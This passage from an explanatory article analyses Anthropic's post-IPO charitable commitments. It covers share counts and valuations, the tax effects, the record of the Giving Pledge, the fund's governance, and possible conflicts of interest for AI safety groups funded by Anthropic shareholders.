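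Shareholders bear the cost of the donations in proportion to their holdings. An investor with 1% of Anthropic, such as GIC, is in effect contributing about $1.2 billion at the IPO price. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg presents the coming donations as both a cost to shareholders and a windfall for non-profits.

Little of this cost has appeared in the accounts so far. Matching employees' donations cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, and $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These charges are far below TechCrunch's $53 billion, probably because the accounts use older share prices for some matches and other matches are still to come. The fund's shares don't count as outstanding in the accounts while Anthropic's subsidiary holds them, and they don't substantially dilute other owners until the fund gives them away or sells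 them.

IPO buyers have little reason to complain, because Anthropic disclosed the fund and the match before they bought. Series H investors have more reason to complain, because they agreed a price in May and the company didn't announce the fund until October. Anthropic compares the extra 2% awards to the escalating stock awards that many technology companies give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead. The comparison is fair on dilution, but executives' awards may also encourage them to raise the value of the remaining shares.

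### Rebuilding the $156 billion estimate

TechCrunch valued Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion on the first day of trading, when the shares were at about $95. The estimate covers the fund, the employees' pledges and the match, but excludes the co-founders' pledges. Dividing the dollar estimates by $95 gives share counts that can be valued at any price:

| Promise | Shares (millions) | At $83 | At $95 | At about $126, 4 December |
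|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | $70 billion | $80 billion | $107 billion |
| Employees' pledges | 242 | $20 billion | $23 billion | $31 billion |
| Company match | 558 | $46 billion | $53 billion | $70 billion |
| TechCrunch's total | 1,647 | $137 billion | $156 billion | $207 billion |
| Co-founders' pledges | 1,348 | $112 billion | $128 billion | $170 billion |
| Everything | 2,995 | $249 billion | $285 billion | $377 billion |

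Canelakes gives TechCrunch's total at the IPO price as $136 billion, and the difference is due to rounding. The S-1 gives the fund's exact share count. The employee figures are the least reliable in the table because they depend on an estimate of how much stock staff have pledged.

Anthropic says that "roughly 20%" of its shares will go to the public good. The 2,995 million shares in the table are 17.7% of the June total of about 16.9 billion. The company may be rounding up, or it may know of staff pledges and completed gifts that TechCrunch missed. Its November share sale lowered the percentage to about 16%.

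Canelakes compares the commitments with the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. TechCrunch's total, $207 billion at the 4 December price, is about a third of that, but Anthropic and its staff may take decades to give it. If they spread it over ten years, they would add about $21 billion a year, or 3% of the 2025 total.

### Why charities may have to wait

The lock-up prevents many employees from giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, and a founder who wanted to give away 80% might have to wait until November.

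Even after that, shares can stay in a donor-advised fund for years. A donor can take the tax deduction in the year of the gift and decide later which charities to support, and the law sets no minimum annual payout. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, including Daffy, which makes it likely that much of the staff money will pass through them. Some accounts pay out nothing, but US donors as a group pay out more than a fifth of the money in these funds each year, according to annual surveys by the National Philanthropic Trust, which is itself a provider.

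Spending the money well also takes time. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A charity with a budget of $5 million usually can't spend $100 million sensibly the next year, because it has to hire people and learn whether its methods work at a larger scale. A delay can help if donors use it to prepare, but the size of the gift then continues to depend on the share price.

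### Who may receive the money

The founders haven't published a list of recipients, but their history gives some clues. Pollard reports that Amodei and Jared Kaplan, while sharing a car as doctoral students, discussed which charities do the most good. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic's founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. Its supporters often give to global health, animal welfare and research on the dangers of AI.

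AI safety groups will probably get some of this money from individual founders and employees. They have less reason to count on the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic says it does its own safety research and wants the fund to do other things. At least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US government savings program for children, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose comments Pollard cites. That suggests the founders will give to a wider range of causes than their links to one movement imply.

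The amounts that Anthropic has already committed are much smaller:

- $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on jobs
- $150 million for Claude Corps, which pays early-career workers to help non-profits use AI
- $50 million for non-profits in and around San Francisco, which a local foundation will hold in a donor-advised fund and pay out through 2027

These add up to $400 million, about 0.2% of TechCrunch's total at the 4 December price. Distribution of the San Francisco money has begun, with a first $500,000 going to a food bank, a shelter and two other local programs. Claude Corps gives each of at least 400 host organizations $10,000 and free use of Claude, according to Fortune (2026). The cash grants therefore total at least $4 million. The hosts also get the fellows' work, and Anthropic may gain some future customers.

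Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts this as policy spending and leaves it out of the charitable total. Anthropic promised in its October announcement that the Public Benefit Fund's shares will never pay for lobbying or political giving. According to Token Runner, the S-1 does not include that promise.

### Will the founders keep their word?

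The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signers promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Like the Anthropic founders' pledges, it is not legally binding.

The Giving Pledge's record is poor so far. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, found in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) that only eight of the 22 US signers who had died had met the pledge. Among the original signers still alive, only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half their wealth. Many of the others had become far richer since signing because their investments gained more than they gave away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

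If the Anthropic founders kept their pledges only as often as the 22 signers who have died, about 36% of the pledged stock would reach charity, or $41 billion at the IPO price. This estimate is crude because it relies on a small group and counts partial gifts as zero. Living signers can still keep their promise through their wills, so it is too early to say they have failed.

The Anthropic founders have some advantages over most Giving Pledge signers. Unlike many other technology founders, they don't need to keep most of their stock to keep control of the company. They also thought about giving long before they were rich. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell, which researches charities, about his own donations.

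When the company was worth very little, the founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth. They would still be billionaires after doing so, which makes the pledge easier to keep financially, but the same was true of the billionaires who haven't kept theirs. The best evidence of whether the founders will keep their pledges will be how much they transfer in the year after their lock-up ends. They could make the pledges binding by moving shares to donor-advised funds before choosing charities, as Amodei has done with a small part of his.

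### Do taxpayers pay for part of it?

Giving away shares can save a lot of tax. A founder who sold $1 million of stock that cost almost nothing would keep about $630,000 after federal and California tax. Donating the shares instead avoids that tax and lets the charity sell them for the full $1 million. The founder can also deduct their market value from taxable income. The public therefore gives up tax revenue to support causes that rich donors choose.

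The tax deduction will cover only a small part of the founders' giving. In general, a donor can deduct gifts of appreciated stock only up to 30% of income each year, and can carry any excess forward for five years. The $280 million that each founder made in the IPO would allow a deduction of about $84 million, or around 0.5% of a $16 billion pledge. Avoiding tax on the gains matters more, but a founder who kept the shares until death would avoid it too, and the heirs would get the money.

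Employees can use the deduction more fully because stock awards may give them very large wages in a single year. Each dollar they donate will therefore cost California and the federal government more in lost tax revenue. Anthropic normally gets no deduction for moving shares into a company it wholly owns, so it gets no tax benefit until the fund gives something away.

### Who decides what counts as the public good?

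Private donors will choose how to use sums larger than many government budgets. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, attacked the choices he expects people at Anthropic to make. Olson reports that Budowich pointed to Amodei's 2010 remark that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death".

Any large health donor has to make a comparison of this kind, even if the remark sounds cold. Choosing between malaria nets, which mostly save young children, and tuberculosis treatment for adults means putting relative values on those lives, whether or not anyone writes them down. Amodei at least stated his figure openly, so others could challenge it. The better objection is that nobody elected him to set it. That objection applies to everyone with a large private fortune, whether they give it away or keep it.

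The Public Benefit Fund has somewhat more outside control. Anthropic's board directs it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of that board, though Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats needs additional approval. Still, the same directors are also responsible for Anthropic's business, so they might prefer gifts that improve its reputation. Rao (2026) points out in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that Anthropic announced the fund while public reactions to AI were growing more negative. The founders' pledges and the employee match are much older, so public relations can't explain all of the company's giving.

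A non-profit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board, whereas Anthropic's board controls its fund. Olson values the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which is probably out of date because it implies the same $500 billion valuation as OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's fund and a legal duty to pursue charitable purposes, though its independence in practice depends on who sits on its own board.

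### Paying the people who judge Anthropic

Some AI safety groups test AI companies' models or campaign for stricter rules. If Anthropic's founders and staff became their main donors, these groups might hesitate to publish a finding that hurt the company. A damaging report could offend the donors and lower the share price, reducing the value of their next gift.

Fundraising can have a similar effect before anyone gives money. *incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that charities may all pitch directly to Anthropic's employees and be tempted to mislead them. Each charity gains by contacting employees first, but if hundreds try to, employees will struggle to tell the best projects from the best pitches.

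There are some protections. Anthropic's employees choose their charities individually, and some may want to fund the company's critics. Donors can't take back money they have given, and a charity that sells its shares immediately no longer depends on their price. A testing group can also limit or refuse donations from people with Anthropic stock.

None of these protections removes the hope of future gifts, which would be the strongest influence on a group that needs money every year. The problem is worse in AI safety than in global health, because a malaria charity has no reason to criticize Anthropic and can draw on many other donors. Groups that assess Anthropic would be more credible if they published how much of their income comes from its shareholders.
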